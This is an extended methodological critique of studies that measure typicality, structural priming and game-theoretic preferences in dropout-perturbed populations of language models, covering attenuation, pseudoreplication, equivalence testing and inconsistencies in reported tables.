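Persistence under dropout may not be a separate measure from the initial correlation. A correlation that starts at 0.5 has further to fall than one that starts at 0.2, so it will last longer even if dropout weakens both by the same proportion at each step. Showing that persistence adds something would require comparing categories that start with about the same correlation but differ in training frequency.

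### Disagreement among the variants

A population also shows how much the variants disagree about each item. Roberts and colleagues expected more disagreement about atypical items, because people are less certain about these too. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the fifty probabilities divided by their average, because the standard deviation tends to grow with the average. Suppose the variants give "bird" an average probability of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.06 after one item, and 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.006 after another. The second standard deviation is ten times smaller, but it is three times larger relative to the average.

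As items became less typical, disagreement among the variants rose in masked models but fell in causal models, where it was highest for the most typical items. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", which might make a causal model's completions of such sentences uncertain. They could not test this because OpenAI has not released GPT-2's training data. The difference more likely comes from the prediction task than from the training text alone, because RoBERTa's training data included OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's web text, yet RoBERTa showed the same pattern as the other masked models.

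The pattern in masked models could partly result from how probabilities work. If a mask changes the log-odds of a word, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount s, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)s, which is (1 − p)s relative to p. With s = 0.2, a probability of 0.6 changes by about 8%, and a probability of 0.05 changes by about 19%. Masks that change the log-odds of both words equally therefore produce more than twice as much relative disagreement for the less probable word.

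In a masked model, "bird" is more probable after "robin" than after "penguin", so this calculation alone predicts more relative disagreement about penguins. It cannot explain the opposite pattern in causal models. If the probabilities in those models are all very small, the factor 1 − p is close to 1 for every item and makes no difference. Measuring the spread of the log-odds would avoid the problem in both kinds of model.

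Only the masked models fit the paper's summary of the experiment, that language models strongly show typicality effects in population uncertainty. Later studies examined whether such disagreement among model variants matches human uncertainty in other tasks.

### Whether single models overestimate the effect

Random noise in a measurement lowers its correlation with anything else, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Roberts and colleagues did not average the variants' answers before calculating the correlation, so every data point included the noise from one mask. The lower correlation in the population therefore does not necessarily show that the base model exaggerated the behaviour.

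Suppose the base model's probabilities for the items in a category have a correlation of r with typicality. The masks add random variation whose variance is a fraction q of the variance between items. If the researcher averages the answers of k variants for each item first, the expected correlation is about

r / √(1 + q/k).

With r = 0.45 and q = 0.5, pooling the individual answers of fifty variants (k = 1) lowers the correlation to 0.45/√1.5, or 0.37. Averaging the same fifty variants first (k = 50) lowers it only to 0.45/√1.01, or 0.448. The value of q is only an illustration, but any noise from the masks lowers the pooled correlation to some extent.

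The calculation assumes that each item's average probability over many masks equals its probability under the base model, and that the random deviations from that average are independent between variants and unrelated to typicality. The amount of noise can differ between items. The assumption about the average is the most doubtful, because the base model is not exactly the average of its variants. If dropout systematically changes which items get high probabilities, the correlation can fall for a reason other than random noise.

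Researchers can distinguish a real fall from attenuation by averaging over more and more variants. The next table compares the two, using a real fall to 0.38 as an example.

| Variants averaged per item | Noise only | Noise and a real fall to 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

As the researcher adds variants, the correlation rises back to the base model's value if the drop was only noise, but levels off below that value if the drop was real.

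Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, describe the same problem in psychology. They studied tasks in which people have to ignore distracting information, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In their example, with a realistic amount of noise and number of trials, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks appears as 0.33. Adding trials per participant reduces this bias, whereas adding participants only makes the biased estimate more precise. In a population study, the items correspond to the participants and the variants to the trials, so averaging over variants is the way to remove the bias.

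The correlation can also be corrected afterwards with a formula Charles Spearman published more than a century ago. It divides the observed correlation by √(r_xx · r_yy), where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of each one's variance that is not noise. In the example above, the pooled answers have a reliability of 1/1.5, or 0.67. If we treat the human ranking as free of error, the corrected correlation is 0.37/√0.67, or 0.45, which is the original value. The formula is unstable when reliability is low, so averaging the fifty answers for each item is safer. In simulations by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

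Averaging the variants' answers also makes the comparison with people fairer. Rosch's ranking comes from the ratings of 209 people, so most individual quirks have cancelled out. Comparing it with the answers of individual variants leaves noise only on the model's side. A single person's ratings would presumably match the group's ranking less closely than the group average does, but that wouldn't mean the group exaggerates typicality.

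The strongest evidence of a real change comes from RoBERTa Large. Roberts and colleagues plot its probabilities against typicality rank, with one fitted line for the base model and one for the population, and describe the two relationships as quite distinct. Noise would scatter the points more without systematically tilting the line, so dropout probably did more to this model than add noise. But a flatter line does not necessarily mean a weaker correlation. If dropout halved every probability, the slope would halve but the correlation would not change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison does not help either, because noise alone can spread out the answers enough to produce a gap.

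Testing the claim that single models overestimate typicality therefore requires averaging the variants for each item before computing the correlation. Until someone does this, the lower population correlation could be mostly attenuation. The lower figure does measure how closely one randomly perturbed copy follows typicality, but "true correlation" suggests something else.

### Sixty items and three thousand answers

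The plot for RoBERTa Large also shows a confidence band around each line, the range of lines that fit the data reasonably well. The population's band is much narrower than the base model's, which Roberts and colleagues call an obvious benefit of the method. The usual calculation of the band treats every data point as independent, so the 3,000 answers from fifty variants on sixty tools should make it about seven times (√50) narrower than the base model's sixty answers would.

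The fifty answers about a hammer are not independent, however. They tend to be high or low together because they come from copies of one model answering one question. Treating them as separate evidence is pseudoreplication, which can change results drastically. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the measurements as twenty independent ones gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value of 0.00000027, apparently overwhelming evidence that the average is not 50. An analysis with a sample size of two gives an interval of −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.29. Measuring the same two rats more times would narrow the wrong interval further without adding information about rats in general.

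The error is common. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which did not give enough information to check.

The design effect applies here too, with the items as the groups. The correlation in its formula is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of measurements by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For n groups with m measurements each, it is

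n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

The paper *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* applies it to heart cells. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, 200 cells, 20 from each of ten rats, carry about as much information as 19 independent cells.

With sixty items, fifty variants and an intraclass correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 answers have an effective sample size of 3,000/45.1, or about 67. The confidence band should then be only about 5% narrower than with a single answer per item. Adding more variants would barely narrow it further, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 60/0.9, which is also about 67. Noisier masks lower the intraclass correlation, so each variant adds more information. In the attenuation example, with q = 0.5, the correlation is 0.67 and the effective sample size is about 90.

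Pseudoreplication also makes it easier for a correlation to count as significant. With 3,000 independent answers, a correlation of 0.04 would pass the usual 5% threshold, but with 67 it would have to reach about 0.24. So the finding that nearly all categories had a significant effect is weaker than it sounds, and a few might fail a stricter test. The insignificant results are more informative, because if the correlation for tools failed such an easy test in three of the populations, it must have been close to zero or in the wrong direction there.

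This problem does not affect whether a typicality effect exists. Misra and colleagues had one answer per sentence from each model, and with 565 sentences even their lowest correlation was clearly significant. The measure of disagreement also avoids the problem, since it gives one value per item however many variants there are. The p-values for the correlations in that analysis were only below 0.08, a looser limit than the usual 0.05.

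The narrow band correctly shows how the average line for these sixty tools varies with the masks. But researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about how a model treats tools, or about categories in general, and that conclusion also depends on the choice of items.

One remedy is a regression with random effects for items and masks. For item i and variant j it has the form

yᵢⱼ = α + β · rankᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

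where y is the probability of the category word (or its log-odds), β is the effect of typicality, uᵢ is a random offset for the item, vⱼ is a random offset for the mask, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. The item offset accounts for the similarity between the fifty answers about a hammer, so the uncertainty of β depends mainly on the number of items. The mask offset is needed because PopulationLM reuses each mask, and one mask may raise the probability of "tool" in all sixty sentences. Letting β vary between masks as well would show how much the strength of the typicality effect differs from variant to variant, something a single checkpoint cannot reveal.

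A simpler remedy is to average the fifty answers for each item and analyse the sixty averages, which also deals with attenuation. Researchers who want to make few assumptions about the distribution can draw sixty items at random with replacement, keep all fifty answers for each, average them and calculate the correlation. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the confidence interval. Resampling the 3,000 answers individually would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

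### Training frequency and two awkward categories

Roberts and colleagues checked whether word frequency could explain the typicality effect. A model might do better with "robin" than with "penguin" if "robin" were simply the more common word. Using published counts for BERT's training data, they found no correlation between an item's typicality and its frequency, and only a very weak one (−0.08) between its frequency and the probability from BERT. Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between items within a category.

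For the BERT population, the paper compared the strength of the typicality effect in each category with the average frequency of the category's items. The correlation was 0.7 across all ten categories and 0.98 without tools and toys, the two that did not fit.

A correlation of 0.98 means that frequency accounts for 96% of the variance between categories, while a correlation of 0.7 means it accounts for only 49%. The 0.7 estimate is also very imprecise because it comes from only ten data points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The interval for 0.98 runs from 0.89 to almost 1, but it is valid only if the researchers decided to leave out these two categories before they saw the results. There are 45 ways to remove two categories out of ten, and removing the two that fit worst will nearly always raise the correlation.

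Roberts and colleagues report both numbers and give a reason for the exclusion. People prefer to name things at what is called the basic level, so they would normally call a hammer a hammer and not a tool. "Tool" and "toy" may therefore be unnatural labels for many items in those categories. But the same is true of other categories that remained in the analysis. People also normally say "chair" rather than "furniture", "car" rather than "vehicle" and "apple" rather than "fruit". To justify dropping only tools and toys, one would need to measure how natural each label is for all ten categories, without looking at the typicality results.

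The figure of 0.7 is the better summary of the evidence, and it fits the conclusion that typicality effects tend to be stronger in categories that BERT saw more often. It does not show that frequency causes the stronger effect, since common categories may differ from rare ones in other ways. Shani and colleagues have since released machine-readable typicality ratings that include 18 categories from a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Researchers could use the categories that are not on Rosch's list to test the relationship on data that was not used to find it.

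## Sentence structure priming: a reported absence and its dispute

Structural priming is people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard or read. After "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker", a speaker becomes more likely to say "The guest threw the pot to the lady", because both sentences use the prepositional object structure, with "to" or "for". After "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken", a speaker becomes more likely to say "The guest threw the lady the pot", which repeats the double object structure. The sentence heard or read first is called the prime, and the one that follows is the target.

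The prime and target in this example share no words, so only the order of their parts can carry over. Psychologists therefore treat priming as evidence that people represent grammar separately from words, and researchers have looked for it in language models for the same reason. Roberts and colleagues tested for it in dropout populations and concluded that language models tend not to show it.

### The original finding

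That conclusion contradicted Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, which appeared in a journal the following year. They measured priming as

log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure).

The two primes have the same content and differ only in structure. If the target is twice as probable after the matching prime as after the other, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means that the prime's structure made no difference. Because both terms concern the same target, its baseline probability and any boost from simply following another sentence cancel out.

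Sinclair and colleagues built about 1.3 million sentence pairs from templates. In their main set, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs and are not closely associated in meaning. The set pairs each target with ten primes and covers active and passive sentences as well as the two structures above.

They tested eleven causal models on this set. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had positive scores for all four structures. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5% of cases for active sentences, 65.4% for prepositional objects, 72.1% for double objects and 81.0% for passives, where chance would give 50%. The smaller GPT-2 models had positive scores for every structure except prepositional objects.

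Some models had a positive score for one structure and a negative score for its alternative. The smallest DialoGPT, a GPT-2 model with extra training on dialogue, gave even active sentences a higher probability after a passive prime than after an active one. Sinclair and colleagues call this a bias and do not count it as priming. A short additional test showed the same bias in the masked models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

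### Three conditions and fifty variants

Roberts and colleagues took their sentences from this collection and measured the probability of each target with no prime, after a prime with the same structure, and after a prime with the other structure. They split 3,000 examples in half, reported results from the first half and used the second as a check. They tested all fifty variants of each model in all three conditions, which gives 450,000 probabilities per model.

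Roberts and colleagues first used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether a matching prime made the target more probable than no prime did. This paired test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. For the models that passed, they calculated how much of the gain a prime with the other structure also produced, and the correlation between the two gains across sentences.

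| Model | Preference for a prime over none | Share of the gain also produced by the other structure | Correlation of the two gains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.42 | – | – | None |
| BERT Base | 0.27 | – | – | None |
| BERT Large | 0.47 | – | – | None |
| GPT | 0.14 | – | – | None |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.82 | 93% | 0.89 | None |
| GPT-2 | 0.96 | 96% | 0.93 | None |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.99 | 98% | 0.94 | None |
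| RoBERTa Base | 0.99 | 98% | 0.70 | Marginal |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.99 | 96% | 0.67 | Marginal |

Roberts and colleagues do not define the numbers in the first column. The numbers appear to be the share of the ranks that favours the prime, with 0.5 meaning no preference. On this reading, the BERT models and the first GPT showed no preference for a primed sentence. GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed a strong preference, but it was nearly as strong when the prime had the wrong structure.

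### Why the table does not establish an absence

Structural priming can occur even when a primed sentence is less probable than an unprimed one, although Roberts and colleagues hold that the primed sentence must be more probable. Suppose a target sentence has a probability of 0.010 alone, 0.008 after a matching prime and 0.004 after the other structure. Both primes lower the probability, but the target is still twice as probable after the matching one, which Sinclair and colleagues would score as 0.69. The BERT models and GPT failed the Wilcoxon test, so Roberts and colleagues never compare the two structures in these four of their nine models. The figures for these models are below 0.5, with p-values close to 1. This suggests that a preceding sentence made the target less probable, but leaves open whether the structure of that sentence mattered.

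For the other five models, the paper defines the crucial ratio in two opposite ways. The text divides the gain from the other structure by the gain from the matching structure, and the table heading does the reverse. Under the text's definition, a value of 0.96 means that the matching prime did slightly better, as structural priming predicts, but under the heading's it means that the prime did slightly worse. The text's definition is probably the intended one, because the paper's discussion follows it.

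Each ratio has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001, so none of the five intervals includes 1, the value for no difference. Taken literally and under the text's definition, the results show a small but reliable priming effect in all five models. The intervals are probably too narrow, partly because of pseudoreplication. Roberts and colleagues report that the two halves of the data agreed to within 0.02. If any ratio differed by nearly that much between the halves, the true uncertainty is many times larger than 0.001. A ratio of 0.98 would then be compatible with no difference, but DistilGPT-2's 0.93 would be harder to reconcile with it.

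The ratio is also a poor measure of how strong priming is. The paper's formulas average the raw probabilities of whole sentences, which can differ enormously. (Sinclair and colleagues give an average of around 10⁻¹⁸ for their sentences.) A few relatively probable sentences can therefore determine the result.

Suppose there are ten sentences, with probabilities in units of 10⁻¹⁸. Either prime raises the first sentence from 100 to 1,100. The matching prime raises each of the remaining nine from 1 to 4, and the non-matching prime raises each from 1 to 2. The total gain is 1,027 after the matching prime and 1,009 after the non-matching one, so the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.98. But nine of the ten sentences are twice as probable after the matching prime, and the average score on the earlier measure is 0.62.

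The correlation has a similar weakness. If the matching prime always produced exactly double the gain of the other prime, the correlation would be 1 despite a large priming effect. The high correlations in the GPT-2 family are therefore not evidence against priming. RoBERTa's lower correlations mean only that its gains from the two primes were less closely related, which is not evidence for priming.

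A paired test would have answered the question. For each sentence and variant, it would subtract the log probability after the other structure from the log probability after the matching one, then check whether the average difference is above zero. Stored masks make this test possible, and Roberts and colleagues collected the necessary data, but they don't report one.

### The population or the new design

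Roberts and colleagues cite both of their experiments as evidence that single models overstate human-like behaviour. In the typicality experiment, they showed the base models' correlations next to those of the populations. In the priming experiment, however, they changed the measure, added the unprimed condition, used different models and applied dropout all at once, so any of these changes could have produced the negative result.

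| | Measure used by Sinclair and colleagues | Measure used by Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Priming in most models | Not reported |
| Population | Not reported | Little or no priming |

Testing the base models with the new measure and the populations with the old one, using the same models and sentences, would separate the causes. If the base models also showed no priming under the new measure, dropout would not be responsible. If the populations scored much lower than the base models on the old measure, dropout would have weakened the behaviour. Roberts and colleagues evidently had the base models' probabilities, since they compared them with the populations' probabilities in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. That test found large gaps in most of the GPT-2 family, but a gap can arise even when dropout changes all three conditions equally and leaves the priming effect unchanged.

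The disagreement between the two papers is also narrower than it looks, because their main samples shared only DistilGPT-2, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. The population study did not include GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the two models with the most consistent priming. BERT and RoBERTa had already failed to show proper priming as single models, so a negative result for their populations does not show that testing a single checkpoint had given a misleading result.

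Pooling different structures could also hide an effect. If a model scores +0.5 for passive targets and −0.5 for active ones, the average is zero even though the structure of the prime matters a great deal. Roberts and colleagues report one result per model and do not break it down by structure.

### Later tests on single models

Later studies have found priming in many more models, though it is often stronger for one structure than the other. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) applied the original study's measure to GPT-2 Large, Llama-2, Falcon, Mistral and several versions with further training. Only 26% to 38% of items had positive scores for both the prepositional and the double object. Most models strongly favoured the double object, and the newer ones did so more than GPT-2 Large.

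Jumelet and colleagues traced part of this imbalance to the measure. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. Any boost a prime gives these words raises one structure's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. When they scored only the words from the point where the sentences differ, the correlation between the two scores in Llama-2's chat version weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

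They also found that repeated words strengthen priming, including small words such as "to" and "the", which matter little in human experiments. But as in people, an unusual prime had a stronger effect than an ordinary one. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) contrasts a theory in which a recent structure simply stays active with one in which people learn from their prediction errors. Only the second predicts a stronger effect from surprising primes, so the pattern is hard to explain as repetition alone.

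Sinclair worked on both studies, so evidence from another group is valuable. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used sentences from published experiments on people. They calculated one structure's share of the combined probability of that structure and its alternative. For example, if the prepositional target has a probability of 0.04 after a prepositional prime and the double-object target has 0.01, the prepositional share is 80%. If these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02 after a double-object prime, the share is 60%, and the priming effect is 20 percentage points. Their statistical model included a random offset for each item.

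All seven of Michaelov and colleagues' models showed significant priming within Dutch, Greek and Mandarin. A more demanding test used a prime in one language and a target in another, so that the two sentences shared almost no words. Most of the models showed priming on eight of the twelve such sets. The results within one language need some caution, because two of the models showed priming in Greek although their intended training data included no Greek. Michaelov and colleagues think these models were probably reacting to a repeated Greek function word.

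In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) used the design closest to that of the population study. They gave seven recent models the beginning of a sentence, such as "The student sent the", and recorded which structure each model used to complete it. The beginning followed no prime, a prime with neither structure, a prime with the other structure or a matching prime. The table gives the share of completions with each structure for two of the models.

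| Model and structure of the completion | No prime | Prime with neither structure | Other structure | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B, prepositional object | 10.5% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| EuroLLM-9B, double object | 3.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prepositional object | 10.1% | 9.3% | 21.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, double object | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 8.2% |

In all seven models, matching primes outperformed primes with the other structure by 3.8 to 11.2 percentage points for prepositional objects and 2.7 to 7.3 points for double objects. Every difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

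These figures partly support Roberts and colleagues' concern about the unprimed comparison. By their ratio, the other structure accounts for 45% to 77% of the gain in completion rates for prepositional objects and 11% to 40% for double objects. A researcher who compared only primed and unprimed sentences would therefore overestimate structural priming. But these shares are far below 93% to 98%, and a substantial difference between the structures remains.

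Pucci and colleagues labelled the completions with an automatic classifier that made many mistakes. In a check against human labels for EuroLLM-1.7B, only half of the completions that the classifier marked as prepositional objects were labelled correctly.

None of these studies used dropout, so they cannot show whether priming persists across a population of perturbed models. They do find it in separately trained models from several families, which is better evidence about language models in general than fifty perturbed copies of GPT-2 would be. The claim that language models tend not to show structural priming is probably wrong for causal models, but masked models have been tested much less.

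### When a missed effect is the costly error

A missed effect can be harmful when someone acts on the belief that a behaviour is absent, though Roberts and colleagues think it does little harm. A researcher who trusts the negative result on priming might put many test sentences into one prompt, and each sentence could then influence the answer to the next. Pucci and colleagues mention a related risk for studies that use language models to simulate human speakers. The harm is greater in a safety test, where missing a dangerous behaviour could lead a company to release the model.

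Pucci and colleagues' own data show how easily a small sample misses a real effect. They labelled 2,700 completions by hand, 100 for each combination of model, structure and condition. In this sample, unrelated primes significantly raised the rate of prepositional objects in only one of three models, and only compared with no prime. No increase was significant for double objects. Most effects were in the same direction as in the full data.

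In the full data, EuroLLM-1.7B produced a double object in 6.9% of completions after a double-object prime and in 3.9% after a prime with the other structure. If these are the true rates, comparing 100 completions from each condition has about a 15% chance of giving a significant result. Reaching the usual target of 80% takes almost 900 completions per condition.

The same problem may explain some of the negative results in Michaelov and colleagues' study. With 32 German primes and English targets, all seven models showed effects in the expected direction, but only one effect was significant. The original experiment on people also found only a small effect with these sentences.

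As with the items in the typicality experiment, adding sentences increases statistical power more than adding variants. Dropout may also shrink an effect without removing it, so detecting the same behaviour can take more sentences with a population than with its base model.

### How to report that an effect is absent

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is negligible or that the study was too small to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes the two. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter. If the 90% confidence interval of the measured effect lies entirely between minus and plus that size, the researcher can report that any effect is too small to matter, with an error rate of 5%.

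Suppose the limit for priming is ±0.10 on the log scale, or a change of about 10% in a sentence's probability. The researcher averages the fifty variants' differences for each sentence, and these averages have a standard deviation of 1.0 across sentences.

| Sentences | Average difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | Any effect is too small to matter |
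| 1,500 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 | There is an effect, which may or may not matter |
| 100 | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.19 | Undecided |

An ordinary significance test would give "not significant" for both the top and bottom rows, although only the top row supports a claim of absence. The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, but Sinclair and colleagues' collection pairs each target with ten primes. The researcher should therefore first average the results for each target and use the number of targets, not pairs, as the sample size. Each structure also needs its own interval, because opposite effects can cancel out in a combined average.

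A researcher could use human data to choose the limit. Sinclair and colleagues point out that when probabilities are very small, their score is close to the log odds ratio, the measure used in a large review of priming experiments on people. The limit could then be, for example, a quarter of the typical human effect. If a population stayed within that limit while its base model exceeded it on the same sentences, that would be good evidence that the behaviour was overstated when measured on a single checkpoint.

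## Choices in games: which models were called stable

Roberts and colleagues later used populations to sort models into dependable and undependable ones. In their study of strategic preferences, which first appeared in 2024 and then at a workshop in July 2025, they looked for open models that could guide robots working alongside people. Someone who asks for help carrying a heavy box expects the helper to choose a sensible way of lifting it without precise instructions. A language model can fill that role only if its preferences resemble a person's and remain stable when the situation changes slightly.

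### Five, ten or twenty points

The first experiment asked a question with an easy answer. The prompt assigned 5, 10 and 20 points to three options called A1, A2 and A3, and ended with "A1 is". The researchers recorded the probability that the next word was "best", then did the same for A2 and A3. This is counterfactual prompting again, with the option's label changed each time.

The labels can appear in six orders and the values can be assigned to them in six ways, which makes 36 prompts. With three options per prompt, each variant answered 108 questions and each population of fifty answered 5,400. The experiment covered nineteen models, from fewer than 100 million parameters to more than 10 billion, and repeated the procedure for each with "worst" in place of "best".

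Three definitions turn the probabilities into verdicts.

- Value-based preference: the probability of "best" has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.3 with the number of points.
- Self-consistency: the probability of "best" rises with the points and the probability of "worst" falls.
- Brittleness: the base model has a value-based preference and its population does not.

The cut-off of 0.3 is a textbook rule of thumb for the strength of a relationship, though Roberts and colleagues describe a correlation of that size as significant. With 108 independent answers, a correlation of 0.19 would already be significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.3 is also fairly weak. If the probabilities are roughly normally distributed, a model at the cut-off rates a 20-point option above a 5-point one in about 70% of comparisons, versus 50% for a model that ignores the points.

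A model that always picks the right option could still fall below the cut-off, because the correlation pools the answers to all 36 prompts. Suppose that in every prompt the 20-point option gets a probability 0.01 higher than the 10-point option, and the 10-point option gets 0.01 more than the 5-point option. If the average probability of the three options varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the Pearson correlation is only about 0.08. Counting the prompts in which the 20-point option got the highest probability would avoid this problem.

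### A table that contradicts its caption

Only five of the nineteen models had a value-based preference. In the text, Roberts and colleagues judge Solar and Mistral stable and Gemma and Llama-2 brittle, but the "Stable" column in their summary table shows the reverse.

| Model | Value-based preference | Self-consistent | "Stable" column | Verdict in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Yes | Yes | No | Stable |
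| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Stable |
| Gemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brittle |
| Llama-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brittle |
| Phi-2 | Yes | No | No | None given |

The contradiction appears in both the 2024 and published versions. The table's caption, the abstract and the conclusion all name Solar and Mistral as the stable models, so the column heading should probably be "Brittle". Phi-2 would then count as stable but inconsistent.

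Even with the right heading, the verdict is based on a slightly different kind of change from the one a robot faces. Roberts and colleagues want models that do not change their strategy because of small irregularities in the context. A robot's surroundings change while its model's weights stay fixed, but the dropout test repeats the same question with altered weights. The 36 prompts do vary the context, but only by rearranging one template. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that a different framing could still affect their results.

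### What a cut-off hides

Each variant has its own correlation between points and probability, so a population of fifty variants produces fifty correlations. Roberts and colleagues plot all fifty but do not give a rule for combining them into one verdict. If the rule is that the average must reach 0.3, a small difference can change the verdict even when a larger one does not. In the following invented example, the standard deviation across variants is 0.07 for model A and 0.14 for model B.

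| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's correlation | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Average across fifty variants | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Verdict | Brittle | Stable |
| Change | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 95% interval for the change | −0.07 to −0.03 | −0.49 to −0.41 |
| Variants at or above 0.3 | 39% | 64% |

Model B was called stable even though it lost 56% of its correlation and more than a third of its variants fail the test. Model A lost 15% and was called brittle. Reporting the change in correlation with its interval, next to the two correlations, would show how dropout affected each model. Some of the drop would be attenuation, as in the typicality experiment.

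The interval in the table accounts only for variation from the choice of masks. To account for variation from the choice of questions, a researcher would write several templates with different wordings and point values and resample those as well.

The definition of brittleness also covers only the loss of a preference, so it doesn't apply when the population shows a preference that the base model lacks. Models that start just above 0.3 are the most likely to be called brittle, since a small drop is enough.

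### Sensitivity to labels

If a model chooses options by their points, it should not matter whether an option is called A1 or A3. Roberts and colleagues tested this with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the probabilities together and compares the ranks of the three labels. Larger base models tended to be less sensitive to labels, with a correlation of 0.39 between size and this measure, compared with 0.06 among the populations. They conclude that populations may respond less to superficial information, because dropout often removes the parts of the network that react to it.

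The correlations do not support that conclusion. A correlation near zero means that size did not predict label sensitivity among the populations, which would also be true if every population were highly sensitive. With nineteen models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 0.7 for the base models and −0.4 to 0.5 for the populations, so the two correlations may not differ.

The researchers do not say whether they pooled the variants' answers for the test. If they did, sample size could produce the same pattern. With three labels, the p-value is about e^(−H/2), where H is N − 1 times the share of the variation in ranks that the labels explain, and N is the number of answers. If the labels explain 1%, the p-value is about 0.59 for a base model's 108 answers and 2 × 10⁻¹² for a population's 5,400. Nearly every population would then look extremely sensitive to labels, whatever its size.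 Comparing the share, H/(N − 1), would be fairer because it does not grow with the number of answers.

### From paired answers to a preference

The four self-consistent models, including the two brittle ones, then played two games. Roberts and colleagues compare two options in a game, such as cooperating and betraying, to decide which one a population prefers. They run one test on the probability of "best" and another on the probability of "worst" because an option can be unattractive without its alternative being attractive.

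| Option favoured by "best" | Option favoured by "worst" | Preference of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Strong, for cooperating |
| Cooperate | Neither | Partial, for cooperating |
| Neither | Cooperate | Partial, for cooperating |
| Neither | Neither | Indifferent |
| Cooperate | Betray | Indifferent |

"Worst" counts in favour of the option after which it is less probable. The last row is meant to avoid a false preference when both "best" and "worst" are more probable after the same option, since the model may simply be more likely to produce some judgement after that option.

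A preference counts as strong when the results for "best" and "worst" agree, however small the difference in probability. For example, a population has a strong preference if every variant gives "best" a probability of 0.301 after one option and 0.300 after the other, and the reverse for "worst".

Each of the fifty variants evaluates both options, so the results are paired. Roberts and colleagues note this but name the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is for two independent groups. The paired version is the signed-rank test, which the priming study used. Suppose six variants give "best" probabilities of 0.12, 0.22, 0.32, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.62 after one option, and each gives exactly 0.02 less after the other. The signed-rank test uses the six differences, which are all positive, and its p-value is 0.03. The rank-sum test ignores the pairing and compares two groups with nearly the same values,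 so its p-value is about 0.7.

The paper may name the rank-sum test by mistake, because its description of the null hypothesis, one group under two treatments, fits the paired test. If it did use the rank-sum test, it lost the main benefit of stored masks, and some of the populations it calls indifferent may have had a consistent preference.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between staying silent and betraying the other. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Mutual betrayal is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Even so, people often cooperate by staying silent. Roberts and colleagues cite a large study in Tokyo in which people tended to cooperate when the stakes were low and to betray when they were high.

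The game is disguised as two stories about sharing a device. The low-stakes story is about an air conditioner shared with a roommate, and the high-stakes one is about a life support system in space. In both, using the device counts as betrayal.

| Who uses the device | Result for me: air conditioner | Result for me: life support |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Cool | Live 4 years |
| Only me | Cold (what I want) | Live 10 years |
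| Only the other person | Hot | Die tomorrow |
| Both | Warm | Live 2 years |

The Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 populations had a strong preference for leaving the air conditioner to the roommate, while Gemma's had no clear preference. In the life support story, all four had a partial preference for using the system. For Solar and Mistral, this was entirely because "worst" was more probable after the cooperative option, as "best" was not more probable after the selfish one. Roberts and colleagues conclude that self-consistent, non-brittle models tend to cooperate as humans do and respond to the size of the stakes.

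Llama-2 followed the same pattern, even though it had been judged brittle in the points experiment. Gemma, the other brittle model, behaved differently in only one of the two stories. That classification was therefore a poor guide to behaviour in this game.

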